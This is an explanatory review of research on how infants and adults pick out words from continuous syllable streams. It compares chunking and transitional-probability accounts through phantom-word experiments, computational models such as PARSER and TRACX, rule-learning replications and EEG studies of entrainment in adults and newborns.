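Endress and Mehler devised the phantom-word test in 2009, and Endress and Langus later adapted it to shapes. The original language had six spoken words, including *tazepi*, *mizeru* and *tanoru*. The phantom word *tazeru* never occurred, but these three words together contain all its links, including the one from *ta* to *ru* two syllables later. Every syllable belongs to two words, so each of these links has a probability of 0.5, the same as the links in the real words.

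In the experiments summarised in *Beyond transitional probability computations* (Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat, 2012), 161 adults listened for between 5 and 40 minutes, then chose words over phantom words 51.2% of the time. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so a true preference much above 54% is unlikely. When Endress and Mehler put 25-millisecond pauses between words, or lengthened each word's last syllable, people did choose the words. Endress and Mehler concluded that listeners can learn links from statistics alone, but need other cues to a word's boundaries before they can store it.

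These results were a serious problem for chunking theories. In simulations, the chunking model PARSER favored words over phantom words after five exposures to each word, while people still had no preference after 600. Perruchet, who helped create PARSER, therefore repeated the experiment with Poulin-Charronnat, testing French students. They used the original language and a second one in which some words and phantom words swapped roles, so that a liking for certain sounds could not explain the results. Everyone listened for about five minutes.

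| Conditions | People | Words chosen over phantom words |
|---|---|---|
| Told to listen as they would to music | 40 | 63.1% |
| The same instructions, at another university | 20 | 62.5% |
| Told to find the words | 20 | 63.1% |
| Told to listen, with part-words added to the test | 28 | 59.8% |

All four scores are reliably above 50%. Together, these 108 people chose the words about 62% of the time, 11 points more than the original participants. That gap is about four times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain it well.

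Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat suspect that the voice affected Endress and Mehler's results. Endress and Mehler played synthetic French speech to Italians, who may have found the syllables hard to make out. The Italians also scored slightly lower than French listeners who heard the same language when the choice was between a word and a part-word (69.9% against 77.1%), but the French figure comes from only 14 people. An unfamiliar voice also can't explain why Endress and Langus found no preference for real sequences over phantom ones when they used shapes.

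If people do prefer words to phantom words, they must have learned more than the links between pairs of syllables, but they need not have stored chunks. In this language, the syllable after *taze* was always *pi*, never *ru*. A listener who predicted each syllable from the previous two would reject *tazeru* without having stored *tazepi* as a chunk.

In the last replication, people also chose words over part-words 71.6% of the time, so they found part-words easier to reject than phantom words. Chunking models predict the reverse, because listeners had heard the part-words and could have stored some of them. Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat offer two explanations. Each phantom word appeared three times as often in the test as each part-word, which may have made it more familiar. Phantom words may also have seemed more like the words than part-words did, just as *potention*, which combines parts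 of *potential*, *intention* and *position*, seems more like an English word than *nalinten*, although people have heard *nalinten* inside "original intention".

People who had stored all the real words might still accept a phantom word because it resembles several of them. This argument from resemblance makes chunking models easier to defend, but it also makes the phantom-word test less informative. Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat acknowledge that Endress and Mehler's original result would then be compatible with chunks.

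Other evidence that links alone can make a sequence seem familiar is harder to dismiss. Adults tell predictable units from less predictable sequences just as well when experimenters play both backwards, although they have never encountered either in that order. Infants learning French prefer made-up words whose syllables often follow one another in French to those whose syllables rarely do, and they cannot have stored words they had never heard. A preference for predictable items therefore does not prove that learners store chunks, although they may also do so.

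### Parts of longer units

Giroux and Rey (2009) tested the prediction about parts of words with a stream of two three-syllable words and four two-syllable words. Adults recognised the two-syllable words better than pairs of syllables from inside the longer words, as chunking theories predict. Endress and de Seyssel (2025), in *The specificity of sequential statistical learning*, argue that links between syllables could produce the same result. A listener who hears the first two syllables of a three-syllable word expects the third, and its absence may make the fragment seem wrong. They also reproduced the advantage for whole words under most settings of a Hebbian network, which stores only associations between syllables.

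The advantage for whole units is not consistent even in studies of vision, although *Structuring the World* treats it as established that adults and eight-month-olds extract chunks from visual scenes. Fiser and Aslin found the advantage in two of their 2005 experiments but not in a third. Slone and Johnson (2015), in *Statistical and Chunking Processes in Adults' Visual Sequence Learning*, did not find it when adults saw shapes one at a time. The adults recognised pairs from inside a triplet about as well as separate pairs, which suggests that they had learned links between shapes. In another experiment, however, adults preferred real triplets to phantom ones, which suggests that they had stored chunks.

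Slone and Johnson could explain both results with a theory in which learners keep small chunks as well as the larger ones that contain them. On this theory, *eleph* does not fade when a listener learns *elephant*, so recognising *eleph* is not evidence against chunks. The adults may instead have remembered paths across the screen. Each shape had its own location, so a real triplet traced a path that viewers had seen before, while a phantom triplet traced a new one.

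In 2018 Slone and Johnson reported similar experiments with eight-month-olds. In the first, the stream contained the units ABC, DAC and BE, where each letter stands for a shape in a particular place. The test included the phantom triplet ABE, which they called "illusory".

| Test sequence | Forward probabilities | Backward probabilities | Looking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC (real triplet) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | longest |
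| CBE (part-triplet) | 0.33 and 0.50 | 0.33 and 1.00 | intermediate |
| ABE (phantom triplet) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 1.00 | shortest |

The infants distinguished ABC from ABE, although the two have the same forward probabilities. In the next two experiments, the stream contained only the triplet ABC and the pair DE. Infants looked less at DE than at BC, which was part of the triplet, or CD, which crossed the boundary between the two units. The links in BC and DE were equally reliable, so Slone and Johnson concluded that infants had stored ABC and DE as chunks and found BC less familiar than DE.

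Two years later, Slone and Johnson reinterpreted their results in a paper with Endress. They point out that the backward probabilities are strongest for ABE and weakest for ABC. If infants relied on those probabilities and preferred novelty, they would look longest at ABC and least at ABE, as they did. This would also explain why the infants seemed to prefer familiar sequences in the first experiment and unfamiliar ones in the others. Slone and Johnson had originally attributed the switch to boredom, since only 11% of the infants in the first experiment had lost interest in the stream before the test, compared with 35 to 56% in the others. But the infants who had lost more interest did not have stronger novelty preferences.

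Endress and colleagues accept that infants probably stored chunks in the two experiments with ABC and DE, but they doubt that transitional probabilities were the reason. With only two units in random order, the same unit comes up twice in a row about half the time, and such repetition helps people remember what they hear or see. A fourth experiment had four units, so immediate repetitions were rarer. Infants looked longer at part-pairs than at either kind of predictable pair, which indicates that they had learned the links but is not evidence that they had stored chunks. However, they also saw each unit half as often, which could equally explain the lack of evidence for chunks.

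The test procedure may have helped infants tell DE from BC. Each test sequence played repeatedly, with a short pause between repetitions. Repeating DE produces only transitions that occurred in the stream, while repeating BC puts B after C, which never happened in the stream. An infant who tracked transitions across the pause could have noticed this without storing any chunks.

### Asking people what they remember

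Endress and de Seyssel asked adults to recall the words directly. They used the four words from the 1996 part-word experiment, or four others that included its part-words. Each word occurred 90 times in just under four minutes. Some people heard a continuous stream, and others heard the same words with a silence of about a fifth of a second after each. Everyone tried to learn the words, counted backwards for 30 seconds, and then had up to a minute to say or type whatever they remembered. Finally, they chose between words and part-words in a forced-choice test. The analysis excluded people who scored below 50% on this test, because the study was about what successful learners remember.

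The larger version of the experiment ran online, with 56 people in each group after these exclusions.

| | Continuous stream | Silence after each word |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen over part-words | 74% | 95% |
| Sequences recalled per person | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| People who recalled any words or part-words | 17 of 56 | 39 of 56 |
| Average share of words among these | 59% | 100% |
| Recalled sequences that began with the first syllable of a word | 45% | 73% |

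After hearing the continuous stream, 82% of people recalled no complete word, although as a group they preferred words in the forced-choice test. Some people recalled only words and others only part-words, as if each had started at some syllable and continued from there. When silences separated the words, people recalled words and no part-words, so the recall task was possible. Endress and de Seyssel conclude that statistical learning helps people predict syllables but not find where words begin and end, and that it does not create **declarative memories**, the kind people can deliberately recall.

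*Chunking or not chunking?* reports a similar contrast in adults who responded to sequences of visual targets. Their recognition suggested that they had formed word-like units when the sequences were clearly separate, but it depended more on transitional probabilities when the sequences ran together.

The case against chunks is weaker than the 82% suggests, partly because the forced-choice test had only four pairs of items. Someone who guessed throughout would score at least 50% about two-thirds of the time, and the guessers who passed this 50% cutoff would average just over 60%. The online group did better than that, but the 13 people in a laboratory version averaged 62% after the continuous stream, so they may have failed to recall words because they had learned very little.

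Of the 56 online participants, 38 also recalled at least one fragment, a pair of syllables in an order that had occurred in the stream. On average, 75% of these pairs came from inside a word, reliably more than the 67% expected by chance. Chunking models build long units from shorter ones, so a learner might have stored *pabi* but not yet *pabiku*. This analysis would count that person as recalling no word. But learning only the links between syllables would explain the fragments equally well.

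The share of words among the longer sequences is also ambiguous. A person who started at a random syllable and followed the stream would produce a word one time in three. The online participants' share was 59%, which is reliably higher and suggests that some of them knew where words began. Endress and de Seyssel emphasise that it is not reliably different from 50%. They also compare random starting points with a model in which learners always produce words, but a single part-word would refute that model. A fairer comparison would be with a model in which people know only some word boundaries.

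The people who recalled part-words are harder for chunking models to explain. In these models, the strongest chunks determine both what people recall and what they recognise, so nobody who recalls part-words should prefer words in a test. Endress and de Seyssel could not get PARSER to favour part-words even when they tried to bias it towards them. But only about seven people in the online group recalled part-words without any words, and a test with four pairs is too short to establish any one person's preference.

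If listeners need pauses to store a unit, statistics could still help them divide the short phrases between pauses. A child who hears *thebaby* as one group has to work out that it consists of *the* and *baby*, not *theba* and *by*. Endress and de Seyssel tested this with three-syllable sequences in which one pair of neighbouring syllables always went together and the other pair varied. After a continuous stream, two groups chose the reliable pair 58.5% and 62.8% of the time. After a stream with silences between the sequences, a third group scored 51.7%, no better than guessing, despite a much longer session. (With a different synthetic voice, people failed even after the continuous stream, probably because the voice produced clicks.)

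Silences therefore seem to help people remember short sequences but make it harder to learn the links inside them. This could be because people who store a sequence whole pay less attention to its parts, much as chunking theories suggest. The effect may also depend on the length of the sequence, since adults in another study learned some of the statistics within ten-syllable phrases.

### Giving the sequences a meaning

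The best-known evidence that listeners extract words from a stream comes from infants learning names for objects. Graf Estes and colleagues (2007) played 17-month-olds a continuous language with four invented words, then showed them unfamiliar objects with names. The infants learned the names that were words from the stream but not those that were part-words, although they had heard both equally often. Erickson and colleagues (2014) found that eight-month-olds could use words from a stream, but not less predictable sequences, to group objects into categories. Isbilen and colleagues (2020) found that people who had listened to a stream were better at repeating strings of syllables when the strings were made of its words.

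In all three studies, the experimenters presented the sequences again after the stream. Endress and de Seyssel therefore propose a two-step explanation. First, listeners learn only the links between syllables from the stream. Then, when they hear *pabiku* on its own, each syllable leads them to expect the next, which makes the sequence easier to take in and remember. On this account, listeners store the word during the second step, when the experimenter has already marked its beginning and end. Infants may also have linked the object to individual syllables, which would reinforce one another more in a word than in a part-word.

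Hearing words in isolation also seems to help infants remember them. Karaman and Hay (2018) found that eight-month-olds could not distinguish predictable from unpredictable items ten minutes after hearing them in running speech, unless they had also heard the items in isolation just after the speech. But most groups had shown no reliable discrimination when tested immediately either, so it is unclear how much they had learned in the first place.

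A test with phantom words could distinguish between the two explanations of the naming results. If infants learned the phantom word *tazeru* as a name as easily as the real word *tazepi*, links would be enough to explain the advantage. If they learned *tazepi* more easily, they must have learned something longer than a pairwise link from the stream. Researchers who think learners store chunks have some reason to expect the second result, given the French replications. Their opponents can reply that adults rarely recall whole words from a continuous stream, and that the tests on which adults do better either present the words again or can be passed without storing them.

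Even if people store no words while the stream is playing, the links between syllables could make a word easier to learn once a pause, a familiar neighbouring word or an object helps them pick it out. How much this helps children is uncertain. Most words are rare, so a child may not hear them often enough to form strong links between their syllables. And when the meaning is clear, people can learn a new word after hearing it once or a few times.

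## Which learning procedures behave as people do?

Psychologists have turned both sides of this dispute into computer models. Each model takes in a stream, changes what it stores and then gives every test item a score, so researchers can run it on the sequences that people heard and compare the results. The earlier string of *kori*, *sari* and *nume* is long enough to show how six of these procedures work:

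ko ri sa ri nu me nu me sa ri nu me

### Procedures that learn links

The simplest procedure counts syllables and syllable pairs, calculates the transitional probabilities and cuts the stream at every local minimum, a link weaker than those on either side. The transitional probabilities of the eleven links in the string are 1, 0.33, 1, 0.67, 1, 0.33, 1, 0.33, 1, 0.67 and 1. Every second link is a local minimum, so the cuts fall between the words. The rule needs no fixed cutoff, so it can cut the fairly strong link between *ri* and *nu* because both neighbouring links are stronger.

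Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network (1990) learns by predicting the next syllable instead of counting. At each step, it receives the current syllable and a copy of its own internal activity from the step before, which carries a trace of earlier syllables. When the next syllable arrives, the training algorithm adjusts the network's connections slightly to reduce the prediction error. After a long stream of these words, the error is small at *me*, because it always follows *nu*, and large at the start of the next word, which could be any of the three. Elman found this pattern when he trained a network on sentences without spaces, where the error was high at the first letter of a word and tended to fall towards the end. He did not propose the network as a theory of how people learn words, as French, Addyman and Mareschal (2011) point out in *TRACX*, but other researchers soon used it as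 one.

A Hebbian network links elements that are active at the same time. Endress and de Seyssel used one with an artificial neuron for each syllable. Hearing *nu* activates its neuron, and the activity then fades. Some of it remains when *me* arrives, so the connection between the two neurons strengthens. Less remains when the next syllable arrives, so the connection between *nu* and that syllable strengthens less. All the neurons also inhibit one another by an amount that learning does not change. To test the network, the researchers present an item and add up the activity of all the neurons. More activity means the item is more familiar.

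### Procedures that learn units

PARSER stores chunks that compete with one another. At each step, it takes in one, two or three units of the stream, a random number that stands in for everything that might influence how much a listener takes in at once. A new chunk starts with a weight of 1, and a chunk that the model encounters again gains 0.5. Every chunk already stored loses 0.05 through forgetting, including one that has just been repeated. Stored chunks that were not repeated lose another 0.005 if they share a syllable with what the model has just taken in. A chunk disappears when its weight reaches zero, while one with a weight of at least 1 counts as a single unit the next time it occurs.

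Suppose the random numbers for the string are 2, 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2. PARSER then takes in *kori*, *sarinu*, *me*, *nume*, *sari* and *nume*.

| Chunk | Steps at which it occurred | Weight after six steps |
|---|---|---|
| *nume* | 4 and 6 | 1.40 |
| *sari* | 5 | 0.95 |
| *sarinu* | 2 | 0.79 |
| *kori* | 1 | 0.74 |

Only *nume* is now strong enough to count as one unit. The accidental chunk *sarinu* will disappear in about 16 steps unless it comes up again. Random pieces that match a word or part of one recur more often than pieces that straddle a boundary, so words gradually replace the other chunks. Finding one word also helps the model find the next, because the chunk after *nume* starts at a true word boundary. Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat cite evidence that adults and even six-month-olds also use a familiar word to find the new word beside it, as a child who knew *look* could find *here*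 in "Lookhere!"

TRACX, the model of French and colleagues, is a neural network that forms chunks. It has two input slots and learns to reproduce whatever is in them. When *ko* and *ri* first fill the slots, the network reproduces this new pair badly, so *ri* moves to the left slot and *sa* enters the right. After enough exposure to *nu me*, the network reproduces it almost perfectly. Once the largest error falls below a fixed limit, a compressed code for *nume* goes into the left slot and the next syllable enters the right. *Nume* can then become part of a longer chunk, but only if the same syllable follows it often enough. Both TRACX and Elman's network learn by reducing errors, but the errors in Elman's network are in predicting what comes next, while those in TRACX are in recognising what it has just received.

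Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009), in *A Bayesian Framework for Word Segmentation*, treat the task as a search for the most economical vocabulary. Their model gives a probability to every possible way of cutting the stream. It works through the proposed words in order and calculates the probability of each one from the words before it:

P(next word is w) = (n(w) + α × P₀(w)) ÷ (N + α)

Here N is the number of words so far, and n(w) is how many of them were w. P₀(w) is the probability of generating w as a new word, which is the product of the probabilities of its sounds. The constant α sets how probable new words are in general. Under this formula, a word that has already occurred is much more probable than a new one, especially if the new one is long.

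With α set to 1 and each of the five syllables given a probability of 1/5, the first *nume* in the string has a probability of 0.013 and the third has a probability of 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words gives the probability of the whole division.

| Proposed division | Different words | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| kori sari nume nume sari nume | 3 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| kori sarinume nume sarinume | 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
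| ko risa rinu menu mesa rinu me | 6 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| every syllable a word | 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The true division is about 9,000 times as probable as the one that puts every boundary a syllable too early or too late. But it is less than twice as probable as the one that joins *sari* and *nume*, because that pair occurs twice in this short string.

Twelve syllables can be divided into words in 2,048 ways, and a real stream in far too many ways to check. The model therefore starts with random boundaries and repeatedly re-evaluates each one, usually keeping changes that make the whole division more probable. It must hold the entire stream in memory, which no listener does. Pearl, Goldwater and Steyvers (2010) discuss the resulting criticism that the model describes an ideal learner rather than a human one.

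### Do the models find the same things difficult?

People make many mistakes when picking out words in an artificial language, so a model that finds every word can be a poor model of people. In *Modeling human performance in statistical word segmentation*, Frank, Goldwater and colleagues (2010) therefore measured what makes the task harder for adults. They used invented words of two, three or four syllables and put half-second pauses between sentences. One experiment varied sentence length, another the total number of words people heard, and a third the number of different words in the language. About 12 people heard each version, then chose between a word and a part-word in each of 30 test pairs.

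They ran the models on the same kinds of languages. All the models found the correct words, so the comparison is only about whether their scores rose and fell with people's. A correlation of 1 means the two patterns match, and −1 means they are opposite. The human percentages are approximate conversions from the coefficients of the statistical analysis.

| | Words per sentence (1 to 24) | Words heard (48 to 1,200) | Different words (3 to 9) |
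|---|---|---|---|
| People's scores | fell from 91% to 61% | rose from 52% to 79% | fell from 89% to 60% |
| Transitional probability | 0.84 | 0.43 | −0.99 |
| Bayesian model | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.98 |
| PARSER | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

No model matched people in all three experiments. Counting transitions did not produce gradual learning because its estimates are nearly correct after a small sample and hardly change afterwards. The Bayesian model reproduced gradual learning better because more evidence made it more certain of the right division.

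Both wrongly predicted that people would find a language with more words easier. In a language of three words, each word can be followed by either of two others, so the transition from one word to the next has a probability of 1/2. With nine words the probability is only 1/8, which makes part-words easier to reject. The larger language is therefore easier for a learner with perfect memory, but people found it harder, presumably because they had more words to remember and heard each one less often. Frank and colleagues found that the smaller number of repetitions did not explain the whole effect, and that the number of different words also mattered.

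PARSER's zeros have a different cause. Frank and colleagues assumed that the probability of choosing an item is its score divided by the sum of both scores. PARSER usually gave the part-word a score of almost zero, so it chose the word nearly every time, whatever the language. When the researchers compared people's results with PARSER's scores for the words alone, the correlations were 0.92, 0.84 and 0.89. PARSER therefore captures quite well how hard the words are to learn, but it does not explain why people find part-words tempting, an effect that also appears in the pooled adult studies, where part-words are harder to reject than nonwords.

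### What happens when models forget

Frank and colleagues then limited the models' memory in two ways. They first gave the models only 4% of the material, for instance 24 words instead of 600. For this test they also added imaginary observations to the transition counter's counts to make its estimates more cautious. After one occurrence of *go la*, a plain counter puts the probability that *la* follows *go* at 1. If the language has 18 syllables and the counter starts as though each had already followed *go* once, its estimate is only 2/19.

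With so little evidence, both the cautious counter and the Bayesian model did worse with larger vocabularies, as people do. But they now improved too slowly as exposure increased, whereas people improved quickly over the first 300 words and more slowly after that.

The other approach gave the Bayesian model all the material, one sentence at a time, but made it forget words whenever its vocabulary grew beyond a set size. One version deleted words at random, another was more likely to delete improbable words, and a third deleted single occurrences of words. All three matched the human pattern in all three experiments, including the early rise and later levelling off. This suggests that people have more trouble remembering what they have learned than taking in the evidence.

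The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Frank and colleagues chose some features of these models after seeing the human results and had only about 20 group averages to fit. Those averages are also noisy. In a condition that all three experiments shared, with six different words, four words per sentence and 600 words in total, people scored about 80%, 68% and 70%. The broad trends are much larger than this variation, but small differences in how well the models fit are not meaningful.

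PARSER included forgetting from the start, but it still learns more easily than people. *PARSER* reports a simulation of 100 listeners exposed to the language from the 1996 adult experiment. By the time they had heard as much of it as the adults did, all 100 had at some point ranked its six words above everything else in memory. They would have scored higher than the human participants.

In another experiment, people listened to the same language while colouring a picture and chose correctly 58.6% of the time. PARSER matched their score when it processed only 3% of the stream. Perruchet and Vinter, who created the model, took this to mean that occasional attention is enough for learning. It could equally mean that PARSER learns from unrealistically little evidence.

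One of PARSER's failures was that it did not reproduce the 1996 finding that adults scored higher on words with high transitional probabilities than on those with lower ones (79% against 72%). Perruchet and Vinter acknowledged this as a shortcoming, but it now looks less serious because the three later replications did not find that advantage either.

PARSER also did worse with the four-word language that infants heard than with the six-word language, whereas people in the experiments of Frank and colleagues found smaller vocabularies easier. Pairs of words recurred so often in the four-word language that PARSER stored them as chunks. Perruchet and Vinter had to increase forgetting from 0.05 to 0.08 per step to prevent this.

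Any model that receives only syllable labels leaves out some influences on how people learn. Perruchet and Tillmann (2010), in *Exploiting Multiple Sources of Information in Learning an Artificial Language*, found that adults' success also depended on how word-like parts of the stream initially sounded, which affected how they used the statistics and the words they had already found.

### Evidence once credited to chunks

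The Hebbian network of Endress and de Seyssel stores no chunks, yet under most settings it reproduced the advantage for whole words over parts of longer words. They ran it on the language of Giroux and Rey, with 143 occurrences of each word and 100 simulated participants for each combination of forgetting and inhibition. In their explanation, hearing the first two syllables of a word ABC also activates C. The connection between A and C is weak because A has largely faded by the time C arrives. Inhibition can therefore outweigh the connection, and C then suppresses A and reduces the total activity. This doesn't happen with a two-syllable word, because it has no third syllable to activate.

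In the simulation, the advantage of whole words over fragments depends on which part of the longer word, ABC, is tested. Whole words scored higher than the opening fragment, AB, under most settings, but the final fragment, BC, sometimes scored higher than whole words when inhibition was very weak or very strong. Giroux and Rey did not separate the two kinds of fragment, so their comparison cannot show whether people respond in the same way. The simulation shows that an advantage for whole words does not prove that people learn chunks. It gives weaker support to the claim that people learn as the network does, because different settings can produce opposite results for BC.

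*Chunk-based incremental processing and learning* (Jessop, Pine and Gobet, 2025) updates chunking theory by proposing that learners keep chunks of many sizes, from parts of words to whole phrases. Learners process a chunk faster the more often they have used it to process speech. Because short-term memory is limited, this speed affects what they can take in next. The paper's computer model, CIPAL, reproduced seven effects from experiments with artificial languages, including preferences for words over phantom words, parts of words, and part-words of equal frequency. It also gradually found words in recordings of speech to children.

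A single model that accounts for both laboratory results and children's growing speed at recognising words improves on one built only for artificial languages. But the effects it reproduces do not settle the dispute about chunks. People do not reliably prefer words to phantom words, so reproducing that preference supports the model only if the French replications are more representative than the original experiments.

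Tests of backward prediction distinguish the models better. Elman's network predicts forwards, and French and colleagues report that standard versions of it could not reproduce the Dijon experiment in which only backward probabilities marked the words, while TRACX could. A new experiment with eight-month-olds used a language in which forward probabilities were the same everywhere, but backward probabilities were 1.0 within words and 0.25 between them. The infants distinguished words from part-words, as TRACX had predicted.

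Bernini and colleagues ran an experiment that set forward probabilities against backward ones. Elman's network and CIPAL followed the forward probabilities, as adults usually did, while PARSER and TRACX2, a later version of TRACX, favored neither direction consistently. Elman's network followed the backward probabilities in a few runs, as a minority of people did, whereas CIPAL's preference did not vary between runs.

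TRACX can explain how people learn from backward probabilities alone, but its successor does not show people's usual preference for forward probabilities. Elman's network shows that preference but cannot explain learning from backward probabilities alone. One chunking model passed the conflict test and two failed, so whether a model stores chunks does not predict how well it does on that test.

### Patterns that carry over to new syllables

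Gary Marcus and colleagues (1999) raised a broader objection to models that learn links between particular syllables. For two minutes, some seven-month-olds heard three-syllable sequences with an ABB pattern, such as *le di di* and *wi je je*, while others heard ABA sequences, such as *le di le*. The infants then heard sequences made entirely of new syllables, and they listened longer to those that broke the familiar pattern, such as *ba po ba* after ABB training.

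Transitional probabilities cannot explain this because *ba* and *po* never occurred during training, so every count that involves them is zero. Elman's network has the same difficulty if each syllable has its own input and output units, because training on *le di di* strengthens the connections for those syllables but teaches the network nothing useful about *ba* and *po*. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants also learn abstract rules with variables, such as "the third element is the same as the second". Other researchers responded with networks that could carry some patterns over to new sounds. One of these, by Sirois, Buckingham and Shultz (2000), learned to reproduce its input, as TRACX does.

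The infant result has not replicated well. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in four Dutch laboratories, using the original syllable recordings and procedure. They tested 96 infants of the same age, compared with 16 in the original study. The infants listened equally long to sequences that followed the pattern and to those that broke it.

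Earlier results had already given reason for doubt. Geambașu and colleagues note that LouAnn Gerken could not reproduce the effect in a pilot with seven-month-olds, although she found rule learning at nine months. In earlier Dutch studies, infants preferred sequences with an immediate repetition whatever they had heard before. A 2019 meta-analysis of more than 60 rule-learning studies found an overall preference for new patterns, but the results varied widely and showed signs of publication bias.

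*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, in which 30 laboratories tested 839 infants between five and 12 months old, using new syllables and several procedures. The infants showed no reliable difference in looking time. A Bayesian analysis found strong evidence that there was no effect, which is more informative than a non-significant result. Age, procedure and whether the infant heard more than one language made no reliable difference, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no evidence of rule learning. *Brief Report* also found none in a follow-up of 86 of these infants over six months.

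The replications remove much of the reason to require a model of infant learning to pass this test. They don't prove that infants cannot learn abstract patterns, because opposite preferences might have cancelled out in the average. But if the balance between those preferences changed with age, as the usual account of infant preferences predicts, a study covering seven months of development had a good chance of detecting the change.

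The logical point about the networks still stands, because a learner that represents every syllable separately and stores only links between them has no basis for recognising ABB in syllables it has never heard. Adults can see that *ba po po* and *le di di* have the same form, so a complete theory of human sequence learning has to explain how. Ji, van Rij and Taatgen (2025) have simulated both statistical learning and the learning of abstract patterns with one model, which builds procedures from general-purpose operations by trial and error. Their simulations also suggest that the processing of abstract patterns may decline with age, whereas ManyBabies found no reliable effect of age between five and 12 months.

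## What do brain recordings show, and how early does this learning begin?

Most of the tests described so far take place after the stream ends, so someone who found the words and then forgot them can score no better than someone who never found them. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording brain activity while the stream plays, usually with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). This method also works with people who cannot take a test, including sleeping newborns.

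### A peak at the rate of the words

Suppose a stream has exactly four syllables a second. Each syllable evokes a brain response, so the recording contains a rhythm of 4 hertz (cycles per second), whatever order the syllables come in. If they form three-syllable words, a new word begins every 0.75 seconds, or 1.33 times a second. Ideally, nothing in the sound itself repeats at that rate, so a peak at 1.33 hertz suggests that the brain has detected the words. Such a peak is called **neural entrainment**. A series of separate responses, one per word, would produce the same peak, although the term suggests an internal rhythm that adjusts to the speech.

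The usual measure is phase coherence. Researchers cut the recording into equal stretches, each a whole number of words long. For each stretch they find the phase of the 1.33-hertz wave, the point it has reached in its cycle when the stretch begins. They treat each phase as an arrow of length 1, like the hand of a clock, and average the arrows:

phase coherence = length of the average arrow

If the wave always starts at the same point, the arrows line up and coherence is 1. If the phases are random, the arrows mostly cancel. A three-minute stream yields 24 stretches of 7.5 seconds, and the average of 24 random arrows still has an expected length of about 0.18. Researchers therefore compare the result with coherence at neighbouring frequencies or with coherence for a stream of syllables in random order.

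Batterink and Paller (2017), in *Online neural monitoring of statistical learning*, played 45 adults 12 minutes of a language with four words and 12 minutes of random syllables. Each syllable lasted 0.3 seconds, so syllables occurred at 3.3 hertz and words at 1.1 hertz. For each person, the researchers divided the coherence in the brain recordings at the word rate by the coherence at the syllable rate. This ratio was higher for the language than for the random syllables. It did not change during the random stream, but it rose from one four-minute block of the language to the next, showing gradual learning that a test given at the end could not have shown.

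Twenty-four of the adults then took tests. In one, they pressed a key when they heard a particular syllable, and responded 79 milliseconds faster when it came last in a word than when it came first. People with a higher ratio sped up more (a correlation of 0.42), but the ratio did not reliably predict how familiar they found the words. Seven people's familiarity ratings were no better than chance, but they also responded faster to predictable syllables.

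### What else could produce the peak?

The ratio from the random stream predicted people's gain in speed at least as well, with a correlation of 0.59, although that stream contained no words. Batterink and Paller suggest that some people tend to group sounds in threes, which would help them with three-syllable words. But the ratio also rises when a person responds weakly to syllables, and the same person could respond weakly in both streams.

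Another problem is that the way they cut up the recording can create a peak from noise. They started a new 10.8-second stretch at every word, so neighbouring stretches shared most of their data. A wave at the word rate completes exactly one cycle between the start of one stretch and the start of the next, so its phase looks the same in both, even if the wave is only background activity. Sjuls, Harvei and Vulchanova (2023), in *The relationship between neural phase entrainment and statistical word-learning*, report that a reanalysis removed the word-rate peak from the random stream but left the main conclusions and the correlations with reaction time intact.

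The sound itself can also have a rhythm at the word rate, for instance if the first syllables of the words are a little louder than the others. Pinto and colleagues, whose study Sjuls and colleagues review, compared a language with a control stream that had a similar acoustic rhythm but no words. Both produced a peak at the word rate. The peak was larger for the language, but the evidence for that difference was weak, and only 31% of the 40 participants individually showed a reliable effect at the word rate or a multiple of it.

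Even a peak that comes from learning does not prove that listeners heard the words as units. The first syllable of each word is the only one listeners cannot predict, so a brain that reacted only to surprising syllables would also react once per word.

In 6 of the 11 studies Sjuls and colleagues reviewed, entrainment was related to how well people did afterwards. One of the six found this relationship only for the syllable rate. Another, by Pinto and colleagues, found it only when comparing people who showed entrainment with people who did not. The most convincing of the others is a 2020 study by Batterink, in which 21 adults later best recognised the words their brains had tracked most strongly. A general tendency to group sounds in threes would not explain this difference between words.

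### Newborns

In *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials*, Teinonen, Fellman and colleagues (2009) tested sleeping newborns, nearly all no more than two days old. In each of two experiments, 15 infants heard ten three-syllable words in random order for about an hour. A silence of 0.2 seconds followed every syllable, so the pauses gave no clue to where words began. The researchers averaged the brain's responses to first, second and third syllables separately, rather than looking for a rhythm.

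In the first experiment, the brain response to first syllables was more negative than the response to the other two, about a third of a second after the syllable began. The second experiment moved the last syllable of each word to the front, to check whether the sounds themselves caused the effect. This time, the response to first syllables differed reliably only from the response to third syllables. The evidence is modest, because the researchers searched 46 overlapping time windows and reported the one with the strongest effect. In the second experiment, even the effect in that window was only just significant. But the effect appeared at a similar time in both experiments, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

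Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2022), in *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, used entrainment with 31 newborns between one and four days old. The infants heard two minutes of random syllables and then three minutes of a language with four words, at four syllables a second. A peak at 1.33 hertz emerged about two minutes into the language, and there was none during random syllables or silence. (The timing is rough, because each estimate pooled two minutes of recording.)

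The researchers then played single three-syllable items to find out what the infants had retained, with short stretches of the language in between as reminders. They also asked 32 adults to rate the same kinds of items after the same amount of listening. For infants whose language contained *dinapo* and *lutiva*, the items included these:

| Item | How it relates to the words | First link | Second link | Adults' familiarity rating |
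|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dinapo* | a word | 1.0 | 1.0 | highest |
| *dinava* | a word with the wrong last syllable | 1.0 | 0 | middle |
| *napolu* | a part-word | 1.0 | 0.33 | middle |
| *napodi* | a word with its first syllable moved to the end | 1.0 | 0 | lowest |

The newborns' brains responded differently to the first two items than to the last two, and the difference appeared during the first syllable. They did not react reliably when an item's second transition between syllables had never occurred in the stream. Fló and colleagues concluded that newborns use transitional probabilities to divide the stream but remember only the first syllable of each word, whereas adults remember whole words.

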